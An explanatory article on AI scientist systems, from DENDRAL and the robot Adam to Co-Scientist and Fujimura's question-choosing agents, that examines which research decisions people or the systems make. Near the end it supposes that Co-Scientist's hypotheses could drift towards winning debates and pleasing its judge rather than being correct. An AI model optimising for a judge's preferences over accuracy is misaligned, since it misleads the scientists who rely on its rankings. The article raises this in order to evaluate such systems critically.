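# AI scientist systems that propose and pursue their own research agendas

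## What an AI scientist system is and which decisions make up a research agenda

An AI scientist system is software, built around one or more language models, that carries out several steps of scientific research. It may propose a hypothesis, write and run the code for an experiment, analyse the results and draft a paper about them. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released a system called The AI Scientist in 2024 that did all of this in machine learning. Google and FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, followed in 2025 with systems for biomedical research. Developers often call such systems autonomous, but the word can mean that a program improves a score somebody else chose, or that it picks its own question and moves on to another when it has an answer. Telling these apart requires checking who made each decision in the research.

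### Language models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces text and code in response to a prompt. On its own, it produces one reply and stops. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Software passes the model's output to a search engine, a code interpreter or a laboratory instrument, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats. This lets an agent write a script for an experiment, run it, and use any error messages to fix it. A swarm is a large group of agents that work in parallel and exchange results.

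The scaffold consists of the prompts, code and fixed order of steps that people build around the model to organise its work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) uses "harness" for one part of it, the program that runs an agent and gives it its tools. Scaffolds matter for any claim about autonomy because they often contain research decisions. If the code allows three attempts per idea and then moves on, a person has decided when to give up on an idea, even if nobody was present while the system ran.

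### One round of research

Suppose a researcher's area, the field in which she looks for questions, is forecasting the next day's temperature. Her research question, the specific thing she wants to learn from one study, is whether soil moisture readings would improve the forecasts. Her hypothesis is that evaporation from wet ground absorbs heat, so days after rain stay cooler than the current model predicts, and the readings should reduce the error on those days. For the experiment, she trains the same forecasting model twice, once with the readings and once without, and tests both versions on a year of weather data that wasn't used in training. In the analysis, she compares their errors and checks that the difference is larger than she would get by training an identical model twice from different random starting values. Then she writes the paper.

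If the improvement appears only in July, she could test whether evaporation explains it, repeat the study in a drier region, or drop soil moisture and look at snow cover. Choosing among these options makes the study part of a research agenda, which consists of the choice of area and questions and the decisions about what to pursue, what to drop and what to do next.

Existing systems cover different parts of this cycle. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sorts them into overlapping classes. An AI scientific assistant supports one or more activities under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out several computational steps. A self-driving laboratory selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain. King reserves the name "AI Scientist" for systems that also generate hypotheses and revise them in light of the results,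 "with a specified degree of autonomy", but does not set that degree. People also commonly apply the term more broadly, to systems that hand their hypotheses to people for testing and to systems that stop after one paper.

### Discovery programs before language models

Computers were producing scientific hypotheses decades before language models existed. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers of science agreed with Karl Popper that there are rules for testing hypotheses but no logic for discovering them. *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery* (Darden, 1997) recounts how Bruce Buchanan and others set a more modest aim for their early programs. They gave up on finding a method that yields true hypotheses and treated discovery as a search problem, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to pick the reasonable candidates out of a large set of possible hypotheses.

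A Stanford team built DENDRAL in the 1960s to search for a compound's chemical structure using its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, used known structures and their spectra to infer the rules for interpreting spectra, so chemists no longer had to write down all the rules.

BACON searched for laws in tables of numbers; *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) dates it to 1978. For example, suppose three invented planets orbit at distances of 1, 4 and 9 from their sun, with periods of 1, 8 and 27. Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program tries their ratio, D/P, and gets 1, 0.5 and 0.33. That ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two to get D²/P, which is 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. That this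 quantity is constant is Kepler's third law. The program found the law in the table, but a person had already chosen distance and period as the columns, which is arguably the harder part of what Kepler did. Darden describes a general difficulty in designing programs that rediscover historical results, which is to avoid both a system that trivially reproduces the known answer and one that cannot find it at all.

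Some programs came closer to choosing what to work on. AM, which Douglas Lenat built in the mid-1970s, explored elementary mathematics using a ranked list of tasks called an agenda. It tried the top task and added new tasks as new concepts appeared. Lenat's follow-up, EURISKO, worked in several domains, including microchip design. KEKADA, from the 1980s, looked for surprising experimental results and planned experiments around them. Kulkarni and Simon used it to model how the biochemist Hans Krebs worked out the synthesis of urea. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010), all three programs eventually needed a person to add more heuristics before they could make further discoveries.

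Most of these programs also worked on data that people typed in or on simulated experiments. Sparkes and colleagues say the programs did not "close the loop", meaning they neither ran their own experiments nor fed the results back into their models of the subject.

### Adam

Adam did close it. A group led by Ross King at Aberystwyth University in Wales finished building this "robot scientist" at the end of 2005, and it worked on baker's yeast. Biochemists knew that enzymes must catalyse certain reactions in yeast, but they did not know which genes encode some of those enzymes. The group called these "locally orphan enzymes" and used Adam to look for the genes.

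In the procedure Sparkes and colleagues describe, the software goes through a logical model of yeast metabolism and lists the enzymes that have no gene assigned. For each one, it looks up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, then searches the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match is a hypothesis of the form "gene G encodes enzyme E". The software then predicts from the metabolic model that a yeast strain without gene G will grow differently when it receives a particular nutrient. Robotic arms and liquid handlers grow the altered strain and normal yeast, each with and without the nutrient, while plate readers record how cloudy the cultures become as a proxy for growth. Statistical software compares the growth curves and accepts or rejects the hypothesis.

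Adam generated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The researchers checked three of its conclusions with conventional laboratory work. A literature search found existing evidence for six more, whose enzymes had seemed to have no known gene only because Adam's database was incomplete. One conclusion was wrong, or at least unreliable. Adam's growth data were consistent with the gene YIL033C encoding the enzyme glutaminase, but the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism. That regulation could explain the same growth pattern, and Adam's model did not represent it. More experiments of the same type would not have exposed the error, because Adam could not generate the rival explanation.

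Adam found out things that nobody had told it, but within limits that people had set. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that the metabolic model, the assays, the space of possible hypotheses and the hardware were all in place before it started. *Rusty C3PO*, a University of Cambridge article about the robot, credits Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir with contributing to the metabolic model and with the basic experimental format, including the growth conditions. They also worked out afterwards why human scientists had missed these genes. The *Supporting Online Material* to the 2009 report on Adam describes the group's demonstration of repeated, fully automatic cycles as a rediscovery of gene functions in one well-studied pathway, so the group already knew the answers. Adam could move from one enzyme to the next, but it could not judge whether orphan enzymes were worth studying.

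King's next robot, Eve, screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery, and King treats it as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories.

### The systems built on language models

Adam needed a hand-written logical model of its subject before it could propose anything. Systems built on language models do not, because they work in ordinary language and code. Coscientist (2023) used language models to plan and run chemistry experiments through laboratory automation. It is unrelated to Google's later system of nearly the same name.

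Sakana AI's The AI Scientist (2024) takes a machine-learning topic from idea to written and machine-reviewed paper, starting from code templates that people wrote. The AI Scientist-v2 (2025) works without the templates. Google's Co-Scientist (2025) generates and ranks hypotheses for research goals that scientists type in. FutureHouse's Robin (2025) proposes biological experiments and analyses the data after people have done the laboratory work. Agent Laboratory (2025) provides agents that act as research assistants and take human input at chosen points, Jr. AI Scientist (2025) extends a paper that a person gives it, and Kosmos (2025) looks for discoveries in datasets. In 2026 Google added ScientistTwo, which tries to improve on published machine-learning methods. The same year, Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a field to work in, with almost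 no scaffold.

### Six decisions

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions that descriptions of these systems tend to treat as one: where to look for a question, which specific question to study, and which of the finished results to report. Fujimura observes that in most demonstrations, people made the first and last decisions. For example, users of The AI Scientist specify a subfield, and the team behind The AI Scientist-v2 picked its most promising finished output for submission. Selecting outputs this way affects what a reader may infer about the system, since one good paper out of three is a different result from one out of three hundred.

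Fujimura's three decisions cover the start and the end of a study. Three more come up in between.

Choosing the test of success is one of the decisions in a research agenda. In the forecasting example, the test is the error on a year of unseen weather. This is an executable metric, meaning that a program can compute it without human judgment, so a system can try many variants and keep the best. Without such a metric, the system has to work out what would count as an answer, and may settle for a test that is too easy. King similarly argues that predictive models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, involve little scientific autonomy even when their predictions are superb, because people define the problem, choose the training data and specify the measure of success.

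A research agenda includes deciding what to do after each result, as the forecaster did when she saw that her improvement was confined to July, and deciding when to stop. A run can end because the money or time ran out, because a person has seen enough, or because the evidence settles the question. Only the last reason reflects a scientific judgment by the system.

Gusev and Bernal Neira arrived at a similar list by comparing earlier systems. They found that each system had at least one of the following: a problem that people chose, a search space or dataset that people built, an objective that a program can score, a fixed stopping point, or a person who corrects the science along the way. Their list leaves out the selection of outputs, and Fujimura's leaves out everything that happens during the run.

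### Bounded assistance and sustained autonomy

In bounded assistance, people supply a goal, dataset or metric, the system works on it for a limited run, and people choose what follows. In sustained autonomy, the system works for days or longer, picking questions, acting on them and using the results to pick the next, without scientific correction by people. Most real systems fall between the two, often at different points for different decisions. The table lists the observations that would place a system nearer one end or the other.

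| Decision | Evidence of bounded assistance | Evidence of sustained autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the area | People name a narrow topic, a goal or a paper to extend | People name a broad field, or nothing |
| Formulating the question | People supply the question or pick it from the system's list | The system writes the candidates and settles on one |
| Selecting the outputs | People choose which results to show | People publish every run, or the system makes the choice |
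| Supplying the test of success | People hand over a metric or the right answers | The system defines the test, and it holds up when outsiders examine it |
| Deciding what follows a result | People, or a fixed step in the scaffold, determine the next task | The record shows a result changing the next question |
| Stopping the run | A clock, a budget or a person ends the work | The system closes a line of work on the evidence and opens another |

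The decisions in the table are not equally important. A person who sets only a broad area still leaves the system plenty of room for autonomy, as a funding agency does for a human laboratory. The decision about what to do after a result matters most, and it is also the easiest to fake unintentionally. A system that writes ten questions on the first day and then works through them in order has chosen its questions, but its results never influenced its agenda. Logs would ideally show that the second question depends on the first answer. A better test would be to rerun the system with an altered first result and see whether it pursues a different question.

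Working out how much people corrected a system requires a careful reading of its logs. Telling an agent to check a control is scientific help, but restarting it after a technical interruption is not. Experts who judge the finished work do not direct it either. Autonomy is also separate from quality, since a highly autonomous system may produce poor research and a tightly bounded run can produce an excellent result.

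Running time, the number of completed steps and the choice of questions can all sound like autonomy, but the first two do not show whether a system chose its own questions. In a 2026 test on open research problems that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, an agent worked for six days, but from the same starting point that two human teams had received. Adam could set up as many as a thousand experiments in a day, but they all tested the same kind of hypothesis. Choosing questions also does not require a long run. Fujimura's agents formulated their own questions and had a draft paper after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work, under a deadline and within an area that a person had set.

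The swarms of Gusev and Bernal Neira are harder to classify. The two researchers report that people chose only the scope, which could be as wide as a whole field, and otherwise contributed process rules, general editorial requests and resources. But the agents had a standing instruction not to stop, which took the sixth decision away from them, and the researchers chose the date, 25 September 2026, on which they froze the output for release.

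## Who chooses the research area and the question

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their swarms a scope and let the agents choose the problems. People give most AI scientist systems much more than a scope, and this input often determines most of the research question. The table lists what each system receives and what it still chooses.

| System | What people supply | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
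| The AI Scientist | A machine-learning subfield and a working code template | An idea to test by changing the template |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | The theme of a workshop, and a selection among its outputs | The idea, the code and the experiments |
| Co-Scientist | A research goal | Hypotheses that bear on the goal |
| Robin | A disease | Experiments and treatments to propose |
| Kosmos | A dataset and an objective | The analyses to run |
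| ScientistTwo | A published problem with datasets, metrics and a method to beat | Which weakness of the method to address, and how |
| The Purdue swarms | A statement of scope, literature and computing tools | The problems and the methods |
| Fujimura's agents | One or two sentences about the area, and a procedure for writing questions | The question and the study |

### From a code template to a whole field

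*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions of The AI Scientist. In each, the user names a subfield and the language model builds up a list of research directions within it. For each direction, the model writes a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan for the experiment, and it drops ideas that a literature search shows are too close to published work. In the template version, people also supply code that reproduces a training run of a popular algorithm. This code narrows the question more than the subfield does, because an edited version of it has to be able to run the experiment.

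The team gave the version without templates a looser starting point, the theme of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The theme was the limitations of deep learning, including ideas for improving it that had not worked. The prompt therefore favoured negative results, and the one paper that scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold reported one. People also filtered the outputs at each stage. For the final three papers, they checked that the idea fitted the workshop's topic, that the code implemented the idea correctly and that the formatting was right. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without the filtering, along with others and at a greater total cost. That is probably true of each paper's text, but people still decided which of the system's questions were worth submitting.

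Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, call their system "fully autonomous", meaning that it needs no help once a person has stated the problem. They evaluated it on problems from papers accepted at major machine-learning conferences. One agent lists the limitations of the published method, and another sends it back for more if the list isn't good enough to guide an improvement. The system then generates ideas that address those limitations. The question is always whether a new method can beat the published one on the benchmarks. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the tasks come with datasets and executable metrics. The original researchers had already decided that the problem mattered and how to measure progress on it.

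The Purdue scopes ranged from one topic, quantum interior-point methods for sparse problems (optimisation algorithms for quantum computers), to the whole field of mixed-integer nonlinear programming (optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers). For several runs, Gusev and Bernal Neira described a field and a named researcher's interests, which the agents used to judge what was relevant. Some descriptions also listed exclusions.

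The two researchers also influenced the topics by picking areas close to their own research or that of colleagues in their department, and by telling the agents to put importance and usefulness ahead of the number of results. They chose which of the agents' candidate topics to write up based on the agents' recommendations and how much of the subscription allowance remained. The agents usually assembled their own literature collections. The researchers observe that a collection's coverage limits what agents can do, because agents find their problems and methods in it.

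A person can also choose the exact question and get an answer to a different one. In a case that Gusev and Bernal Neira recount, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. The hypothesis states that certain special points of a function, its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it settled on a related result and proved that more than 66% of these points lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%.

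### Taking questions from published papers

Mathematicians often state open problems in their papers, so a system can collect questions there instead of receiving them one at a time. Zeyu Zheng and colleagues did this on a large scale in *The Problem Is the Problem* (2026). According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the system mined about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and selected 77 results through automated grading. Experts reviewed only 15 of these, and the team later found that one result was already known. The reviews give a reliable error rate for the 62 unreviewed results only if the team picked the 15 at random.

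*Bolzano* (2026) describes a similar workflow. Language models read papers in combinatorics and algorithms, extract the problems, questions and conjectures that the text states explicitly, and add the definitions needed to make each one self-contained. The system then tries to solve them, and people assess a selection of the answers it flags as possible solutions. People who wrote the source papers also gave the team feedback on many of the results. For papers from STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, the team reports only four results, all of which it checked carefully and the source papers' authors verified. This is a strong check because the people who posed a question are well placed to judge whether an answer addresses it.

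Answering the question that somebody meant to ask is difficult. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a separate project that screened 700 of the problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders examined 200 of them and judged 63 correct but only 13 meaningful, and most of those 13 were rediscoveries.

These systems choose questions in a limited sense. A mathematician who writes that a case remains open has already judged it interesting, hard and unsolved. The system finds the problem, attempts it and keeps it if the answer passes grading. The problems it keeps therefore depend heavily on which ones the model could solve, which is a different criterion from which were most worth solving.

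### How Fujimura's agents write a question

Fujimura gave the agent more freedom. A person set the area in one or two sentences, and the agent wrote its own candidate questions and picked one. The study reports every run.

Four agents take part. A management agent, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code program, fills in the instructions, starts the session, restarts it with fixed messages after usage limits interrupt it, and passes on the review. It gives no research advice. The research agent, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, formulates the question, does the study and writes the paper. The critic, GPT-6 Astra, comments once on the research agent's five best candidate questions. The reviewer, also Claude Opus 5.5, receives the first draft with all the records, reruns the study and writes a review with scores and numbered findings. The research agent then has two hours to revise.

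The instructions allow 12 hours for the first draft. The agent can run at most two experiments at once, each for up to 30 minutes, and all local computation takes place on one laptop. The instructions name no field or topic, but they do contain a hint towards societal problems that researchers can study with open data. The procedure for choosing a question has six steps:

1. The agent writes down the first three questions that come to mind and labels them as obvious. It may still pick one of them, but their score for non-obviousness cannot exceed 2 out of 5.
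2. It lists at least six technologies, from different parts of computer science, that first became possible around 2024 or later. It restates each one as a general capability, then looks for people outside computer science who could not make some judgment without that capability. After checking for public data, it writes at least twelve questions. No technology or field may supply more than a third of them.
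3. It puts each question through six checks. The study must depend on the new capability, so that the technology isn't decoration. Nobody should have already applied the technology, or an existing method, to the same problem. The main result must not follow from definitions or from the way the data are produced. Public ground truth must exist to check any judgments that AI makes. The technology or its outputs must be usable on the laptop, and each possible answer must change somebody's decision.
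4. It searches for prior work on the top five questions, runs short feasibility tests on the top three, and scores every candidate from 1 to 5 for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality, unpredictability, feasibility and strength of verification.
5. It sends the top five to the critic without the scores, verifies any prior work that the critic cites, and records which points it accepts and why. If the critic ranks the candidates or proposes new topics, the agent may not use that as a reason for its choice.
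6. It selects the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. Before starting, it writes down the three most likely objections to the finished study and its responses to them.

In one run, the second-highest-scoring question was whether a general sound-separation model preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped the question under the fifth check in step 3 because it could not get the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. The agent does all the checking and scoring itself, and no software enforces the checks or scores.

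### The 13 development runs

Fujimura developed this procedure over 13 runs, revising the instructions between them. In the first run, the agent had no assigned field and no procedure to follow. It wrote down two candidates, chose a calculation about a version of the birthday problem, a standard exercise in probability, and finished in about 12 minutes of its three-hour limit.

The instructions for the second through tenth runs set the field to computer science, and the chosen studies were mostly about computer systems and tools for AI. In the tenth run, 7 of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or deduplication. The instructions placed similar constraints on the run itself, so the agent seems to have taken its topics from its own working conditions.

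Single phrases coincided with large changes within computer science too. When the instructions invited "problems of the AI era", most candidates from each of two research models were about AI or AI tools. When the instructions named future autonomous research agents as the readers, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 16 of 19 candidates in one run and 15 of 18 in the next about the behaviour of language models or about research practice. After Fujimura changed the readers to researchers and practitioners in the field, gpt-6.1-sol wrote no candidates on those subjects and 11 about computer systems. Candidates recurred when the wording was left alone. The ninth and tenth runs had almost the same setting, and seven of their candidates matched, although neither run had access to the other.

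Before the eleventh run, Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence inviting the agent to research themes such as using open data to discover societal problems, or proposing tools to help solve them. The agent used the same model as in the two previous runs. Of its 15 candidates, 14 concerned societal problems, and none matched a candidate from those runs. The agent had previously studied how to save work by caching, but it now chose to study how drinking water is monitored for PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

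This is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The same revision also added an instruction not to derive topics from the run's resource limits, and it named people who work on the problem as the readers. The research model and its environment changed over the series, and Fujimura alone classified the candidates. No run removed the field without adding the hint, so nobody knows what the agent would have chosen if only the restriction had been removed. Fujimura describes the outcome as "not more freedom but a different area", which seems right.

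The choice of model also affected the candidates. In the thirteenth run, Claude Opus 5.5 worked from Japanese instructions and built 14 of its 15 candidates around Japanese institutions and data. In the two runs before it, gpt-6.1-sol also worked from Japanese instructions but used no Japanese institutions or data. Both models wrote almost only societal candidates under these instructions, but the country and subject differed.

 

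### The five evaluated runs

For the evaluation, Fujimura translated the instructions into English, ran a pilot and then froze the system. The pre-registered plan, fixed before the runs it covered, called for five further runs and excluded the pilot. After seeing the results of three of them, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot as the first of the five and did not make the last run. The study discloses this departure from the plan. The change probably didn't make the results look better, since the pilot's paper later received the lowest average score from the external reviewers.

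All five runs produced a finished paper. The logs contain no research advice from people and no requests for permission. After the start, the research agent received 14 fixed messages telling it to resume and five relayed reviews. Apart from that, a person set an access key and opened a terminal.

The agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields. The largest groups were the environment (17), disasters and water (14), and food and agriculture (12), and the smallest was cultural heritage (3). By Fujimura's classification, every candidate was about society or the environment rather than AI or research practice.

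The five chosen studies are less varied than they look. In every run, the agent's list of new technologies included AlphaEarth, a dataset that condenses a year of satellite observations of each patch of land into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Four of the studies used annual satellite embeddings to examine changes in tree cover, measure the diversity of Swiss crops, map small wetlands, and match wetlands with similar water patterns. The fifth asked what published weather forecasts reveal about the chance that several places exceed a temperature threshold together. The weather model GenCast also appeared on all five lists, and the first "obvious" question was about heat every time. Fujimura attributes part of this convergence to the procedure, because few recent technologies have both public outputs and public ground truth.

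The critic made 119 comments over the five runs, and the agents adopted 89 of them at least in part. The comments never changed which question an agent chose, but they did change how it studied the question. In the Swiss crop study, for example, the agent had planned to use a classified map as reference data but switched to farmers' declarations, because calibrating and validating against the same map would have hidden the map's errors.

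Two of the five main results were null or negative. The tree-cover study found that the corrections it tested did not consistently improve detection of gains and losses. The wetland-matching study could not establish that satellite embeddings add anything to public data on terrain and water. Its first draft was more favourable, but the agent revised the conclusion after the reviewer noticed that scrambled embeddings produced changes as large as the real ones, and that the agent had not applied a rule it had written before seeing the results. Reporting null results is a good sign in a system that picks its own questions, because an agent that reported only successes would be harder to trust.

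The reviewer reproduced the numbers in every draft, so its main objections were about what the results meant. In the tree-cover study, the corrections had little to correct, so the null result was largely predictable. In the temperature study, much of the result followed from mathematical properties of the 50 forecasts it used. The third step of the procedure is meant to catch questions like these, but the agents approved them.

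Fujimura had two other models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, review each final paper twice. They could search the web but did not have the code or data. On a scale from 1 to 10, Gemini gave a mean score of 5.4 and judged all five papers to be at workshop level. Muse gave a mean of 4.1 and judged the paper to be at workshop level in three of its ten reviews and borderline in the other seven. Neither model gave any paper a clear yes for the main track of a top venue. They rated the research questions 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

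No human reviewer has scored the papers, and nobody has calibrated these scores against human decisions. Fujimura plans a human evaluation. Claude Opus 5.5 managed the runs, reviewed the first drafts and drafted the article about the study, under the author's direction. The study covers five runs with one research model, so it can't show whether the procedure, the critic or the model accounts for the quality of the questions.

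### How much one sentence decides

The agents chose their own questions, but a person decided the kind of question. No person picked wetlands over crops or removed the weaker candidates. All 77 candidates fell inside the area that the instructions described, and the development runs suggest that a different sentence in the instructions would have produced different candidates.

A funding agency's call also fixes the area for human researchers, but applicants have different educations and contacts and would probably disagree about where to look. Five runs of one model with one procedure went back to the same satellite data. Running more copies would produce more papers but might not widen the agenda much unless somebody also varied the model, the procedure or the sentence that set the area.

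The sentence that sets the research area deserves the same scrutiny as any other part of the method. A team that reports only that its system chose its own questions leaves out a decision that may have had more influence than anything the system did. Fujimura published each version of the wording with the candidates it produced, so readers can see how the candidates depend on the wording. The natural next experiment would hold the model and procedure fixed and run several area settings many times each, including one with no hint, which Fujimura lists among the things still to test.

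## How systems generate, rank and refine hypotheses

After a person sets an area or a goal, a system has to generate candidate questions or hypotheses and choose which to put forward. Fujimura's agents wrote about 15 questions per run and scored them against a checklist. Google's Co-Scientist can explore thousands of research directions, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), and it ranks its hypotheses by making them compete.

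Gottweis, Weng and colleagues at Google introduced the system in a February 2025 preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist*, and reported it in *Nature* in May 2026 in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. In both papers, every agent runs on Gemini 2.0, a family of Google language models.

### From a goal to a pool of hypotheses

A scientist starts by typing a research goal, which can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The goal can include constraints, such as which experiments the laboratory can run. In one example from the *Nature* paper, the scientist asks for a new hypothesis about how chemical changes to the nuclear pore complex, the gateway into a cell's nucleus, could cause ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

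The system turns the research goal into a list of preferences, constraints and criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis must fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe. The scientist can change these criteria. In a preliminary safety test, the team entered 1,200 harmful research goals, written with help from language models, and the system rejected all of them.

The supervisor agent then puts tasks in a queue and assigns the other agents to them. It periodically checks how many hypotheses there are, how many still need a review, how far the ranking has progressed, and how well new hypotheses do compared with reworked ones. It uses these statistics to decide which agents to run next and when to end the run. The decision to stop can't be a response to experimental results, because the system doesn't run any experiments.

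The generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It may search the web, summarise what is known about the topic and build on that. It may simulate a debate in which several experts argue over a hypothesis and refine it. It may also look for testable assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they held, and link them into a complete hypothesis. Later in the run, the agent reads the existing hypotheses to find areas they don't cover.

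The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are to one another, so the system can remove duplicates and show the scientist a varied selection.

The reflection agent works like a peer reviewer. It starts with a quick review, without web search, to discard hypotheses with obvious flaws. Hypotheses that pass get a full review, in which the agent searches the literature for evidence about correctness and novelty. It can also split a hypothesis into its assumptions and check each one independently of the hypothesis. If an assumption is wrong, the agent assesses whether the hypothesis depends on it or whether a revision could fix the problem.

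Some reviews do more than check for errors. In one, the agent looks for published observations that the hypothesis would explain better than existing theories, though it often finds none. In another, it simulates the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step and notes where it could fail. The simulation's accuracy depends on the model's knowledge of biology, and Gottweis and colleagues assume that leading models know enough to make these predictions.

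### The tournament

The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time. It compares the highest-ranked hypotheses through a debate over several turns, which reduces positional bias, a language model's tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. The others get a single-turn comparison to save computing time. The agent is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it prioritises new and high-ranking ones.

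It converts wins and losses into ratings with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. Suppose hypothesis A, with rating Ra, meets hypothesis B, with rating Rb. A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400))

This is roughly the probability that A wins. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, or odds of ten to one. After the match, A's new rating is

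R′ = R + K(S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. A hypothesis gains few points for beating a much weaker one and many for beating a stronger one.

For example, suppose K = 32. A and B both start at 1200, so A's expected score is 0.5. A wins and moves to 1200 + 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 1216, while B drops to 1184. A then meets C, which is rated 1300, so A's expected score is about 0.38. A wins again and gains about 20 points, moving to about 1236, while C drops to about 1280. C still ranks above A because a single loss doesn't outweigh its earlier record.

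Ratings like these only compare the hypotheses within one tournament, so one hypothesis comes first even if all of them are wrong. Elo also places every hypothesis on a single scale, but a judge might prefer A to B because it is more original, B to C because it is more plausible, and C to A because it is easier to test. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations but consider it a good proxy for relative ranking.

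### Reworking the winners

The evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones. It may fill a gap in the reasoning with evidence from the literature, make the proposed experiment more practical, simplify the hypothesis or combine the best parts of several. It can also write a hypothesis that is deliberately different from them. Each new hypothesis enters the tournament and has to win its own matches. The agent keeps the originals, so a bad revision can't displace a good one.

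The meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates. Suppose the goal is to find an existing drug that could treat ALS, and 90% of the reviews of one candidate mention that it has trouble crossing the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many substances out of the brain. Based on the meta-review, the system adds text to the other agents' prompts so that every later review checks for this problem. The underlying model stays the same. At the end of the run, the agent writes an overview of the top-ranked hypotheses, with suggested experiments and the names of researchers who could be worth contacting.

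### Does a higher rating mean a better hypothesis?

The team's most direct test used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. In the preprint, Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist questions from the hardest subset, each as a research goal. They grouped the system's answers into bands of 50 rating points and calculated the share of correct answers in each band. Because some bands might contain easier questions than others, they also measured each question's difficulty by having Gemini 2.0 answer it 32 times on its own.

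Answers with higher ratings were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. The description of the test doesn't give the number of questions. The result is still useful evidence because people had settled the right answers independently of the system. But these were multiple-choice questions with answers that experts already knew, so the result may not carry over to research hypotheses, which nobody has checked yet.

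The team also studied the effect of more computing time, using 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. They split each run into ten equal stages and compared the ratings of the hypotheses from each stage. The rating of the best hypothesis and the average rating of the top ten both rose as the runs went on.

Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 harder goals and gave their best guess at an answer to each. The team entered these guesses in the tournament alongside Co-Scientist's hypotheses and the answers of five other language models. Co-Scientist's hypotheses finished with the highest ratings, although OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek's R1 were competitive with much less computing. The ratings all came from Co-Scientist's own system and, according to the preprint, may favour qualities that don't match accuracy or what scientists want.

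The experts favored Co-Scientist only slightly. For 11 of the 15 goals, they ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 was the best of the four, but random ordering would give an average of 2.5. Over 11 goals, that difference adds up to about one and a half places, which chance alone could easily produce. Co-Scientist also got the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues say the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings, but also that evaluations this small can't support reliable conclusions.

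When the team used four language models as judges instead, three of them preferred Co-Scientist on the 11 goals in the preprint, and all four did on the 15 goals in the *Nature* paper.

In a larger exercise, six cancer specialists from one institution rated 78 of the system's proposals for using existing drugs against cancer. They gave high ratings on most of the 15 criteria, which included scientific rigour and originality. However, another clinician had already removed the proposals that weren't viable, and the specialists had no human-written proposals for comparison. The ratings show that experts found the remaining proposals sensible, but they don't establish that the proposals were correct.

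### Why winning the tournament is weak evidence

The same family of models writes the hypotheses, reviews them and picks the winners. If Gemini has learned something false about how a protein behaves, a hypothesis that relies on the error will look plausible at every stage. Running more matches makes the ranking more stable but won't expose the error, because each match draws on the same knowledge. For a similar reason, Adam could not catch its mistake about a yeast gene.

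Web search gives the reflection agent outside information, but it made the agent's reviews only slightly more accurate. In the *Nature* paper, Gottweis and colleagues measured how well the reviews separate correct GPQA answers from wrong ones, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The reviews reached 0.643 without search and 0.651 with it, so they get this comparison right about two times out of three on questions that have a right answer. In a separate test, feedback from the meta-review agent raised the AUC from 0.629 to 0.634. The debates may do better than the reviews, but they rely on the same models.

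The feedback between agents creates another problem. The meta-review agent passes on patterns it finds in earlier debates, so later hypotheses may score higher because they are better at winning debates. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system doesn't optimise the rating directly, but an agent that reads a summary of what won and lost can still drift towards the judge's preferences. Ratings would rise with computing time whether the hypotheses were getting better or only more persuasive, so the 203-goal test can't show which is happening.

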